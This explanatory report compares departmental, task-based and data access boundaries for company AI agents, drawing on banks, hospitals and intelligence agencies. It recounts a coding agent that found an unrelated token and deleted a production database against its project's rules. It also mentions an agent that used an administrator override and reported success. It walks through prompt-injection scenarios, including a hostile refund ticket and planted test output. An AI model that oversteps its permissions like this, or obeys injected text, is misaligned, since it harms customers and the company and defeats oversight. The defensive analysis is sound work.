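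With 16 agents on tasks that had several dependent stages, the sequential version scored higher for all three models tested:

| Model | Sequential, with self-chosen roles | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 |

Removing all the structure did not help. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1-mini, agents that chose their roles simultaneously, knowing only what roles the group had taken in earlier tasks, scored 0.503, compared with 0.640 for the central coordinator and 0.724 for the sequential version. The benefit of letting agents choose their own roles also depended on the model. In a separate comparison with roles fixed by the researcher, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5% better when agents chose their own, while GLM-5 did 9.6% worse.

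These results are weak evidence against departments. The central coordinator assigned new roles for each task, whereas a company's departments persist and have their own data and managers. The sequential agents could also read finished work that the coordinator's parallel workers could not see, and Dochkina attributes their success to this. A company might get much of the same benefit by keeping fixed roles and letting each agent read the previous agent's relevant work.

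Neither paper establishes which structure would contain a failing agent. Wang and colleagues argue about the quality of the software agents produce, and Dochkina mainly measures the quality of their answers. Dochkina did test resilience by removing agents, replacing a quarter of the models and changing the rules or priorities, and the sequential version again scored higher than the coordinator. But losing an agent is different from having one that spreads false information or follows an attacker's instructions. The sequential version passes every agent's completed work to all the agents after it, which improved the answers but could also spread a hostile instruction to every later agent.

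Wang and colleagues propose separating the structure people use to govern agents from the environment where the agents work. A finance manager could remain accountable for an agent that shares a workspace with agents from sales and support. The agents would coordinate through the workspace, much as open-source contributors coordinate through shared code. The company would still need to control who can write to the workspace and which agents rely on what they find there. In the AI Village, an empty file in a shared folder convinced several agents that an invented contact list was real.

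## How access boundaries have worked among people

Banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies set access boundaries for their employees long before anyone ran AI agents, and researchers and auditors have examined how well some of them held. In most of these cases, when a boundary interferes with work that people have to do, the institution grants exceptions, and many of these become permanent permissions that nobody reviews.

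Most of this evidence concerns organizational and data boundaries. Few institutions have tried to change employees' permissions for each task, although some hospitals come close by basing access to a patient's records on who is currently treating the patient.

### Roles in a European bank

Before 1990, administrators at Dresdner Bank in Germany set each employee's access separately in each application. This took a lot of work and led to mistakes, so the bank built a central role-based access control system. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) describes the system after about a decade of use.

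At the bank, a role combined an official position, such as group manager, with a job function, such as financial analyst. The 65 positions and 368 functions could form 23,920 roles, but the bank used only about 1,300 for about 40,000 people, or one for every 31. Every night, the personnel database sent the access system an updated list of who held which job. Employees who left therefore lost their access to more than 60 applications without anyone closing each account.

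The system worked less well for people with more than one role. An employee could hold up to four, for instance to cover for a sick colleague or to work at one branch in the morning and another in the afternoon. The software could not activate one role at a time, so these employees had the permissions of all their roles whenever they logged in. Someone covering for a colleague might then be able to request and approve the same payment, unless an administrator noticed the conflict.

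The bank also had hundreds of contractors (consultants, temporary staff and freelancers) who were not in the personnel database. For permanent staff, the personnel department assigned roles and a separate team decided which applications each role could use. That team did both jobs for contractors, which removed the safeguard of separating them. When a project ended, the team usually deactivated a contractor's account instead of deleting it, because many contractors came back. A company's agents may resemble these contractors more than its permanent staff, since they come and go with projects and no personnel department keeps track of them.

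Schaad and colleagues also report that the access system could not keep up with the bank's constant restructuring without a major administrative effort. The bank wanted its next system to recognize task forces and projects that drew people from across the organization. The study describes how the system worked but has no data on misuse, so it is better evidence that a large company can manage roles than that roles prevent harm.

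### Hospital staff who override their limits

A hospital cannot always predict which employees will treat a patient, and refusing a doctor access to a record could be dangerous. Many hospital systems therefore let staff override the limits of their role if they give a reason. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such overrides. Staff used the overrides so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions.

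The hospital had planned to deter misuse by auditing the overrides, but the log was too large to audit, and many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases that explained little. But the more informative reasons showed what access people needed and did not normally have. A hospital could use them to correct its roles so that fewer people would need to override the restrictions.

*Elektronisk pasientjournal og taushetsplikt*, an account by Norway's national health inspectorate, Helsetilsynet, describes similar problems that inspectors found at two large hospital trusts in the same year. Neither trust properly protected patient records from employees who had no legitimate need to see them. The software lacked some of the controls the law required, and the trusts did not fully use the controls it had. Employees who snooped were unlikely to be caught.

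Norway's national auditor, Riksrevisjonen, returned to the subject in 2014 with *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*. Its auditors visited 16 departments at four trusts, interviewed staff, watched employees use the record systems, and checked what those employees could open.

The trusts used three levels of access. Normal access covered patients in active treatment and depended on the employee's role and department. An employee had to enter a reason to open the record of someone who had been discharged or was in another department. Emergency access also required a reason, but it covered every patient, even across the boundary that separates physical medicine from mental health and addiction treatment.

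None of the trusts had a routine for withdrawing access when employees changed jobs within the trust. They did better when employees left, because access ended when their pay stopped. The auditors found unused permissions that were still active, and some employees had access they did not know about.

Requiring a reason did little to limit access, because the software accepted any word or character. Staff said the preset reasons often did not match their work, so even an honest employee might choose an inaccurate one. At three of the four departments the auditors visited in Oslo, employees had also borrowed each other's usernames and passwords, which would put the wrong person's name in the log.

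St. Olav's Hospital told the auditors that normal access generally did not cross the boundary between physical medicine and mental health. But its standard role for doctors in physical medicine included normal access to mental health records, and some physiotherapists, dietitians and pharmacists had this access too. The boundary had weakened because an exception for people who often needed to cross it had become part of their ordinary permissions.

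The University Hospital of North Norway kept the two areas apart more strictly, but when one employee gave a reason to open a record, the software also opened it to other employees in both areas for 24 hours. Midwives could also open records at several hospitals because the organization chart put all of those sites in one department. The organizational boundary was too wide for the midwives, although it was too narrow elsewhere.

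The trusts relied on logs to catch misuse but rarely checked the logs. Employees at Oslo University Hospital opened patient records more than 100 million times a year. The University Hospital of North Norway did 45 log checks in three years, and St. Olav's estimated that it did about ten a year. All four trusts acknowledged that their methods were not suited to detecting snooping.

Stricter roles alone would probably have led to more overrides. In response to the audit, the health minister pointed out that patients with several conditions need care from many employees, including some in psychiatry and some in physical medicine. *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, Norwegian guidance for the health sector, says that roles can help but are not enough on their own. It advises hospitals to treat every case in which employees grant themselves access as a departure from the rules and follow it up, which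 is hardly possible if overrides are part of everyone's daily work.

### Permissions that nobody uses

People and programs often have more access than they need, as with the leftover access at the Norwegian hospitals. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of several cloud services, which found that people and programs used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that automatically test or publish code), which found that 99.8% had more access than they needed.

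The GitHub figure comes from a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues. They counted a workflow as having too much access if it could change the code repository when it should only have been able to read it. GitHub's default settings at the time let workflows do both. The figure therefore reflects GitHub's defaults more than developers' decisions, since most developers had probably never considered what their scripts should be allowed to do.

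The 1% figure needs more caution because an unused permission is not necessarily excessive. A hospital may want a doctor to have emergency access even if the doctor never needs it, and an accountant may use some permissions only at the end of the year. A company that removed the unused 99% would soon block legitimate work. But an attacker who takes over an account can use all of its permissions, including the unused ones.

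Permissions accumulate partly because administrators who want to avoid complaints tend to grant too many. An employee who lacks a permission complains within minutes, while one who has too many may never notice.

### Need-to-know in intelligence

Intelligence agencies require people to have both a clearance and a need to know before they see a secret file. In the United States, such boundaries have failed both by being too tight and by being too loose.

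The 9/11 Commission described the first kind in its 2004 report. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa, and that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The agency did not have them put on a watchlist until late August 2001. An FBI agent working on a criminal case then asked to join the search for Mihdhar. Colleagues refused because they believed the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations did not allow it. The Commission concluded that they had misunderstood the rules. Both men took part in the attacks of September 11.

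Nobody can know whether sharing the information sooner would have prevented the attacks. But the case shows that people may apply a boundary more strictly than its rules require, especially if the rules are complicated and they expect to be punished only for sharing too much. It also shows why the harm a boundary does is hard to measure: an investigator who never receives a file usually does not know what was missing, whereas a leak eventually becomes visible.

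The Commission criticized need-to-know for assuming that an agency can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It wanted agencies to let other agencies search their databases while still controlling access to individual items, and to write reports so that the facts could circulate without revealing the sources.

Some of the sharing that followed was less selective. The State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a military network for secret information. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks. Manning was authorized to use the network, and its controls did not prevent an analyst from copying far more cables than the job required. The State Department then disconnected its database from the network, so people who had used it properly also lost access.

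In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency, leaked a large collection of its documents. Data boundaries are hard to apply to administrators, because they often need broad access to keep systems running even if they have no reason to read what is stored there.

The remedies for these failures are compatible. The investigators looking for Mihdhar needed a few records about particular people, whereas Manning copied a huge number of records on unrelated subjects. A limit on how much each person could read would have been a much greater obstacle to Manning than to the investigators.

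In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed a system of risk tokens for the intelligence agencies. As Parkinson and colleagues describe it, employees would get an allowance of tokens, perhaps renewed each year, and spend them to see secret information. The basic unit was the risk of letting an average person with a secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, and an employee who had become a greater risk would need a manager's approval. Employees could cross boundaries when they had to, but the limited allowance would discourage them from doing so all the time. One concern about later designs for such budgets was that employees would have to keep deciding what to spend.

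### Information barriers inside banks

Banks provide better evidence on whether data boundaries stop leaks, because employees who trade on secret information leave a record. A bank that lends to a company may learn about a takeover or a fall in profits before the public does. Under European Union law, the bank's traders may still buy and sell that company's shares if barriers keep the information from reaching them. Brewer and Nash's policy formalized such barriers.

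In *Know Your Customer*, Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023) tested the barriers at German banks. They combined the national register of loans with about 168 million trades from 2012 to 2017 and looked at how banks traded around the time of 39,994 corporate events. If the barriers worked, a bank should have traded its borrowers' shares no more successfully than other companies' shares.

A bank that traded at random would get the direction right both before and after an event 25% of the time, for example by buying before good news and selling afterwards. The banks' overall rate was 25.7%. But when a bank was a major lender to the company, its success rate was 6.2 percentage points higher around unscheduled news that moved the share price by more than 2%. Haselmann and colleagues estimate that the banks made about €400,000 more per quarter from each such lending relationship.

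The banks did not trade successfully just before a loan began or just after it ended, as they should have if their success came simply from understanding their borrowers' businesses well. Around events that involved a borrower and an unrelated company, such as a merger, the borrower's bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the unrelated company's shares in the right direction. It had no such advantage around that company's other news, so the information probably came from the borrower.

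The data cannot show how the information reached the traders. Someone may have told them directly, but Haselmann and colleagues suggest it could also have passed through the central risk department, which banking rules require and which sees both lending and trading and sets limits for each. Suppose the traders have bet that a borrower's shares will fall, and the lending department learns that the company is about to receive a takeover offer. The risk department cannot tell the traders about the offer, but it may tell them to reduce their position, and the traders can infer that good news is coming. Banks did tend to close such positions before good news, although they would also have done so if a lender had tipped off the traders.

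Some of the trading looks deliberate. Banks built up these positions through many small trades, and their advantage disappeared for events that moved prices by more than 10%, the events supervisors are most likely to investigate.

*China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) examined about 20 million trades in the Israeli shekel between January 2019 and March 2024 and found barriers that appear to have worked. The large banking groups in this market own both dealers, which trade currency with clients, and investment funds. A barrier separates a group's dealers from its funds, but not its funds from each other.

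An unusually large trade often means that a firm has valuable information. Lee and colleagues therefore checked whether firms connected to the one making the trade traded more that day than unconnected firms did. In the table, the increase is in standard deviations, a measure of how much trading normally varies.

| Firm making the large trade | Firm observed | Barrier between them | Increase in trading |
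|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Fund in the same group | Yes | None detected |
| Dealer | Fund that often trades with the dealer | No | 0.76 |
| Fund | Dealer in the same group | Yes | None detected |
| Fund | Dealer that often trades with the fund | No | 0.18 |
| Fund | Another fund in the same group, using different dealers | No | 1.80 |

Funds in the same group shared a great deal when no barrier separated them, so the groups evidently stood to gain from sharing. The evidence against leaks from funds to dealers is stronger, because the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 0.08. For leaks from dealers to funds, they could rule out only an increase of more than 0.53, so a moderate leak remains possible.

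The two studies cover different countries, markets and kinds of information, so they do not contradict each other. Lee and colleagues suggest that timing may matter, because the United States was still introducing its stricter rules during the years of the German study. They list eight earlier studies that found leaks and one that did not, all with data from 2013 or before. The barriers in their own study were also strongly enforced. Banks typically use separate entrances, soundproof walls and recorded communications, and regulators can fine a bank for a weak barrier even if nobody has misused information.

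Another possible reason is that the barriers in the shekel market interrupted very little work. Dealers and funds in the same group almost never traded with each other, so few employees had a legitimate reason to cross the barriers. In the German banks, the risk department had to cross the barrier as part of its job.

### What changes when the workers are agents

Some of these problems should be easier to solve with agents. A company can start a new agent for each task, so it has no old permissions to withdraw after a change of job. It also does not need to give one agent a second role to cover for another, as Dresdner Bank did with its employees. The company loses these advantages if it keeps the same agent for months and adds permissions whenever the agent asks, because the agent will then accumulate access much as employees do.

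A company that shuts down the old agent can also discard its context and stored memory, whereas an employee who changes departments still knows what was in the old files. The company must also find any notes the agent left in shared folders.

Budgets like the one JASON proposed may suit agents better than people. Parkinson and colleagues point out that software can show an agent how much of its budget every possible action would use without tiring it. But in one earlier design, employees were expected to save their budgets partly because running out would make an audit more likely. An agent does not fear an audit, so software has to enforce the limit. A company also can't rely on the threat of dismissal to control an agent. That threat may have made staff at the University Hospital of North Norway more careful after the hospital dismissed two employees and gave nine a written warning over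 breaches recorded between 2011 and 2013.

Asking for a reason is likely to be even less useful with agents than it was in the hospitals, because a language model can write a plausible justification for every request, including one prompted by an attacker. It would be safer to compare the request with a record of the task that the agent cannot edit. Software could do this for every request, whereas the hospitals could check only a tiny fraction of theirs by hand. These checks would still miss an agent that opened the right file and then misused it.

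AI agents can have almost the same problem as the banks' risk departments. If a company separates its lending agents from its trading agents but lets one coordinating agent direct both, the coordinator can reveal secrets through its instructions without quoting any documents. Labels on the coordinator's context would restrict those instructions, but they might also prevent it from doing its job. The company then has to decide which instructions may cross the boundary. For example, it could allow a trading limit that changes only at fixed times, which reveals less about what the lending agents have just learned.

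Making permissions easy to get also does not help an agent that does not know what to ask for. In early 2000, FBI investigators could not have requested a CIA record that they did not know existed. A company could follow the Commission's advice and let agents search an index of records held elsewhere, then request the ones they need. But the index itself can disclose secrets. If a file's title names a takeover target, anyone who sees the title can learn of the plan without opening the file.

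## Which boundaries limit the damage from one failing agent?

Suppose a company's agents work in three departments, which between them own twelve resources:

| Department | Resources |
|---|---|
| Support | Ticket inbox, customer records, outgoing email, help articles |
| Finance | Payment ledger, refund tool, payroll, supplier inbox |
| Engineering | Order database, source code, deployment, web access |

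An agent uses five systems to issue a refund. It reads the ticket in the inbox, checks the customer's record, finds the purchase in the order database, pays through the refund tool and emails the customer. Support owns three of these systems, Engineering owns one and Finance owns one.

If the support agent follows instructions hidden in a ticket, the damage it can do depends on where the company has drawn its trust boundaries.

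### One hostile ticket

| Boundaries | What the support agent can reach directly | Number | Can it complete a refund alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 12 | Yes |
| Strict departments | Support's own resources | 4 | No |
| Departments with exceptions | Support's own resources, the order database and the refund tool | 6 | Yes |
| Task | The inbox, customer records, order database, refund tool and outgoing email | 5 | Yes |

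Strict departmental boundaries expose the fewest resources, but only because the agent cannot finish its work alone. It has to ask an Engineering agent to find the order and a Finance agent to issue the refund. If those agents follow its requests without checking them, the hostile ticket still reaches the order database and the refund tool, and at worst all twelve resources.

If the company makes exceptions to its boundaries so that support agents can use the order database and the refund tool directly, every support agent gets both, even one that is only correcting a help article. Task boundaries give an agent both only while it handles a refund. During that time they also remove its access to the help articles, where an attacker could otherwise use the agent to post a false phone number for customers to call.

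The difference of one resource doesn't measure how much of each resource the agent can use. If the company has 40,000 customers, a departmental permission normally covers all their records, while a credential for one refund can be limited to one customer and one order. With that credential, the misled agent could disclose one customer's record instead of 40,000, which is probably the largest benefit of task boundaries in this example.

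None of the three arrangements removes the lethal trifecta of untrusted text, private data and a way to send that data out. Strict departmental boundaries leave the inbox, the customer records and outgoing email together because all three belong to Support. Task boundaries do the same because processing a refund requires all three.

### Adding rules about secrecy and trust

The company could add a confidentiality rule that a customer's data may go only to that customer, at the address on file, and to the staff handling the case. Suppose an attacker poses as a customer called Farah and asks the agent to email the confirmation to a new address. Software checks the recipient against the rule and blocks the email, even if the agent treats the request as genuine.

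An integrity rule is harder to add because every refund starts with an untrusted ticket, and a strict rule would forbid the agent from making any payment after reading a ticket.

One solution is to divide the work between two agents. The first, which can reach only the inbox, reads the ticket and fills in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Software checks that the order belongs to the customer's verified account and that the company has not already refunded it. The second agent, which can reach the other four resources but never sees the ticket, then looks up the order and issues the refund. The amount comes from the order database, and the refund tool pays only the card the customer originally used.

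If the agent that reads the ticket obeys it completely, the results would be:

| What the hostile ticket asks for | Departments with exceptions | Task boundaries, one customer's data | Task boundaries with both data rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the payroll to an outsider | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Put a false phone number in a help article | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Email other customers' records to the attacker | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
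| Email Farah's record to a new address | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Pay a refund to the attacker's card | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Refund the attacker's own order after a false complaint | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The last request is ordinary fraud, which a human support worker might also fall for. A spending limit or human review would reduce the loss. The company also has to watch for untrusted text elsewhere, such as a customer's delivery note stored in their record. The second agent would read that note unless the company labels the field as untrusted.

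### Task limits in tests with misled agents

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested what happens after an attacker has misled an agent. In each of 128 scenarios, a small language model receives a task involving files, calendars, email or payments, then text containing a hostile instruction. The model chooses its next action once, and software submits it under a broad credential and under three kinds of task-limited credential, restoring the system to the same state each time. Any difference in outcome therefore comes from the credential, not from a change in the model's choice.

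The five models chose an action outside their task 2,054 times. Under the broad credential, 1,649 of these actions went through, and the others failed for unrelated reasons. Harmful actions ranged from 8.9% of decisions for Qwen3 4B to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Under the task-limited credentials, no harmful action went through, and the system never refused an action that the task allowed.

The score of zero is not very impressive, because Hagverdiyev wrote the list of permitted actions for each task by hand and counted an action as harmful only if it was outside that list. A service that enforces the same list will score zero unless it has a bug. How often a misled model did harm with the broad credential is more informative, though stronger models would probably do harm less often. The experiment also leaves out attacks that misuse a permitted action, such as paying Farah's refund to the wrong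 card.

Hagverdiyev also ran a small test on the AgentDojo benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with task limits. The models completed only five of their tasks with broad permissions and six with task limits, so the test is weak evidence on whether the limits hinder useful work.

The evidence is better for dividing a task between agents with different permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents. Before any agent reads the project's files, a separate model call proposes the permissions that the whole task needs, based only on the developer's request and the file names. Software then gives each sub-agent only the ones its own step requires.

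In the CapScope example, one sub-agent runs a project's tests and another edits the code. An attacker has planted an instruction in the test results to replace a security key in a source file. The task may well require changes to that file, so a policy for the whole task would allow the edit. CapScope refuses it because the sub-agent that reads the test results has no permission to edit code.

Bouras and colleagues tried five repair tasks with hostile instructions in five different places. The attacker's action ran in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 with each of the three other setups, one of which used a single policy for the whole task. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, about as many as the others, which completed 68 to 72. The tests were small and covered one kind of work, but the difference in attacks is large. The results suggest that a company should draw its boundary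 around the step that reads untrusted text rather than around the whole refund.

CapScope does not protect confidentiality. Bouras and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to read one file and write another can still copy data from the first to the second. Search commands can also look at files outside the agent's permitted folders. The rule about who may receive Farah's data would still be needed.

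### Combining department ceilings with task limits

A company does not have to choose between departments and tasks. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposed in July that an agent should get a permission only if it passes three tests:

1. The department's ceiling, a fixed list of everything its agents may ever hold, includes the permission.
2. The current task needs it, according to a classifier, a separate model that reads the task description before the agent starts.
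3. It does not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company.

An Engineering agent asked to summarize one page of the company's internal documentation would get permission only to read the documentation, although agents in its department can be granted twelve other tools. The agent takes no part in deciding its permissions, so it cannot argue for more.

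The classifier is the most precise of the three tests and the easiest to attack, because a hostile ticket used as the task description could influence its choice. If that happened, the ceiling and the forbidden combinations would limit what it could wrongly grant.

#### What 600 invented tasks revealed

To develop the design, Noyan invented a software company with six departments and had a language model write 600 tasks that the company's employees might give to agents. The model wrote the tasks without seeing the list of 15 possible permissions. A separate model call then labeled each task with the fewest permissions it needed.

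In 46 cases, the task needed a permission that its department's ceiling did not include. Noyan checked them and found that each described plausible work. Usually, the ceiling was too low. For example, Engineering, Security, and Data and Analytics all received email from outside, but their agents had no permission to read it. Noyan raised several ceilings and made two changes to the policy. One required Legal to send requests for personal data to Data and Analytics instead of querying the database itself. After the model regenerated the tasks under the new policy, three cases remained.

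Departmental boundaries widen even when everyone acts sensibly. To let a few engineering tasks use email, the company must let every engineering agent read text from strangers, unless a second test narrows the permission for each task.

Noyan also checked the model's labels against those of an expert who labeled 60 of the tasks independently. The labels matched 97.1% of the time on individual permissions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa rose to 0.967 after the expert reviewed the disagreements, though a second expert would have made that figure more convincing. The labels matched only 60% of the time on whether a task involved data of low, medium or high sensitivity.

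The gap comes partly from how Noyan counted. Most permissions are obviously irrelevant to most tasks, so they are easy to agree on. The expert and the model chose exactly the same set of permissions for 68.3% of the tasks, which is not far above 60%. But the sensitivity labels had a deeper problem, because the expert divided the tasks that the model had called "medium" almost evenly among all three levels. Noyan concluded that the boundaries of that level were unclear.

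For data boundaries, this is a reason to prefer labels that state a fact, such as whose data it is, over labels that rate sensitivity. People may disagree about whether Farah's order history is of medium or high sensitivity, but they are less likely to disagree about whether it is hers. Knowing that it is hers is enough to apply the rule that it may go only to Farah and the staff on the case.

#### How well the design worked

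*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of the design on 100 of the tasks. Noyan first compared three classifiers. One classified tasks by the words they contained, another was Claude Haiku 4.5 with six examples in its prompt, and the third was RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan trained on the other 500 tasks in about 14 minutes.

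| Classifier | Tasks given a permission they did not need | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

Claude Haiku blocked fewer tasks than RoBERTa-large but granted more unnecessary access. Noyan preferred RoBERTa-large for security and tested the complete design with it, using a stricter threshold for risky permissions.

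Each permission counted for 3, 2 or 1 points depending on its risk, and the 15 permissions totalled 31 points. Noyan measured how many of these points each configuration removed on average. The last column matters as much as the third because removing a permission raises the score even if the task needed it, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

| Configuration | What the agent receives | Risk removed | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
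|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | All 15 permissions | 0% | 0% |
| C1 | Everything under the department's ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| S2 | Whatever the classifier selects | 84.2% | 21% |
| C2 | What both the ceiling and the classifier allow | 84.4% | 23% |
| C3 | The same, without forbidden combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

Task limits removed about three times as much risk as department ceilings but blocked far more work. Noyan decided before the tests that a usable classifier should deny needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that at least 90% of the permissions it grants are needed. No setting of either language model met both conditions. The most effective improvement was to use a fixed list to determine who could send external email, which reduced blocked tasks from 21% to 18%. A company could also have the agent ask a person for the missing permission,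 though this would take that person's time.

Under C2, an average of 4.85 points of risk remained per task. Only about half a point came from permissions the task did not need, so a better classifier could remove little more risk. The rest came from permissions that the task required but a misled agent could still misuse, as in the refund example.

The forbidden combinations had no effect in C3 because the classifier had never granted one. To see whether they would help if an attacker got past the classifier, Noyan applied them to the department ceilings alone. They removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the risk in three departments and none in the other three. They also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the forbidden combination. Software that blocked an agent only when it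 tried to use the second permission would have let those 56 tasks continue, but Noyan has not tested this.

These rules would also do little against a hostile ticket. The rule against combining database access with external email exempts Customer Success and Finance, the departments most likely to handle a refund, because the invented company's policy has them write to customers, auditors and suppliers. A rule about who may receive the data could allow an email to Farah about her order and block one to a stranger about it, which a rule about combinations of tools can't do.

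The evaluation used only legitimate tasks, with no attacks, and Noyan simulated a failed classifier by leaving it out rather than by trying to fool it. The 84.4% therefore measures how much access the design removes, not what share of attacks it stops. The classifier was also trained on the same six departments it was tested on, so it might do worse in a new one. It reads only the initial request, so it cannot predict that an agent investigating a fault will later need the source code.

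### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can do as much damage by mistake. In April 2026, one deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Jarmak recounts this incident, and both companies involved have given first-hand accounts.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, says that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also let its holder delete production data. A single request deleted the production volume and the backups stored with it. Rental businesses opened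 the next morning without records of their recent bookings.

About 30 hours later, the newest backup PocketOS had managed to restore was three months old. Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered the data, although Jarmak's account suggests it was lost for good. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups appear unavailable.

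The two accounts disagree about the token. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but admits Railway did not make it obvious which to choose. Either way, the token had much more power than its purpose required.

Departmental boundaries would not have helped, because the staging system, the token and the production database all belonged to the same engineering work. Limiting the agent's credential to staging would have been safer but not enough, because the agent searched for another credential. The task boundary also had to stop the agent from opening the file that contained the token. The agent took a destructive action without a request, although Crane's project rules prohibited this.

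#### Keeping recovery data out of reach

Even a good task boundary may have a gap, so the company needs backups that the same mistake cannot destroy. Jarmak recommends that no credential available to an agent should be able to delete or alter backups, or shorten how long the company keeps them. The agent may see when the last backup succeeded and whether a test restoration worked. A separate group of administrators should hold the authority to change backups, and an agent should not be able to obtain it through its usual requests for more access.

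In the refund example, this means that none of the three departments' agents should have access to the backups of the order database and the payment ledger. If Engineering's agents could delete both the order database and its backups, a mistake could leave Engineering with nothing to restore from, even though the departmental boundary would protect Finance.

Jarmak also suggests testing both what each boundary blocks and what it allows. The agent attempts a forbidden change with its ordinary credential, which the system should refuse. With temporary extra permission, the agent attempts the one change it is supposed to make, which should succeed, and then a similar destructive change, which the system should block. The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes a role or a tool.

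A delay before deletion can also act as a boundary. Railway already gave people using its website 48 hours to undo a deletion, and after the incident it extended the delay to requests made by software. An agent with permission to delete a volume can still delete one by mistake, but someone has two days to notice and undo it.

#### When success hides the problem

Mistakes with powerful tools are easy to miss if the task succeeds. In one scenario from Yang and colleagues, an agent had to change the request limit for an inventory service in staging. It could have used an ordinary staging tool, but its first action was an administrator override that skipped the usual validation and change procedures. The change worked, and the agent reported success.

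A company cannot judge whether its agents stay within bounds by counting completed tasks. Jarmak cites a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, who built risks into 328 workplace tasks. In about 66% of 6,560 runs, the agent completed its task but also did something the researchers had defined in advance as unsafe. The rate is probably much lower in ordinary work, where tasks aren't designed to be risky.

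Other mistakes stay within an agent's permissions. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, acknowledges that such a system cannot prevent them. An agent with access to two of Farah's orders could refund the wrong one. The task boundary limits the loss to Farah's account, and a person can reverse the payment.

Most agent mistakes may be reversible. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. In 90.5% of the episodes where an agent departed from what the developer wanted, the result was wasted effort and lost trust, but no irreversible harm. That figure excludes mistakes nobody noticed. Still, it suggests that a company can reserve its strictest boundaries for the few actions it could not undo.

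#### When permissions are too narrow

Tighter permissions can also cause mistakes. Jarmak summarizes a practitioner's account, posted on Reddit in January 2026, of a year of using agents inside a company. Small mistakes had large consequences when permissions were too broad, but agents whose permissions were too narrow saw only part of the situation and made poor decisions. Jarmak treats the account as an anecdote that shows how agents can fail, not how often they do.

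Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, describes both problems from experience with customers. People who build agents, especially those who do not know the company's data well, often give them more data than they need "just to be safe". Other agents pass their tests but fail in real use when they encounter data they cannot open. Neither source provides figures, so the evidence that agents fail for lack of access is much weaker than the evidence that broad permissions do harm.

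In the refund example, the five resources do not include the payment ledger. Suppose Farah's bank has already returned the money after a complaint, and only the ledger records this. The order database still lists the purchase as unrefunded, so the agent pays Farah a second time while following its instructions and staying within its permissions.

Jarmak proposes granting read and write access separately. An agent investigating a failed software release could read the settings, logs and running version but not change them. It would then propose a specific correction, such as returning one service to a particular earlier version, and get permission to make only that change once a person or a policy approves it.

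The agent does not need to read the ledger to avoid refunding a customer twice. The refund tool could check the ledger and return only whether the customer has already received the money, so the agent would not need access to anyone's payment history.

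## What goes wrong when separated agents hand work to each other

In the refund example, having one agent read the ticket and another pay kept hostile text away from the agent that pays. But the paying agent sees only the form it receives, so it may have no way to notice if the form is wrong or incomplete. Any boundary that work has to cross carries this risk, whether it follows a department, a data label or a task. Separating agents may therefore move some failures to the handoff instead of removing them.

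Researchers at Microsoft and two universities looked for failures in these handoffs (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026, *EAIR*). They built five simulated company workflows in which agents have different roles, permissions and information, and ran them 1,158 times, using ten models for each workflow. They counted a failure only if a run broke one of the organization's rules and an interaction between agents contributed to the breach. None of the workflows involved prompt injection.

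Ma and colleagues designed each simulated workflow so that a particular failure was possible, and they deliberately left out some safeguards. The failure rates therefore don't show how often such failures happen in companies. The steps that led to each failure and the changes that prevented it are more informative.

### A spending limit shared by several agents

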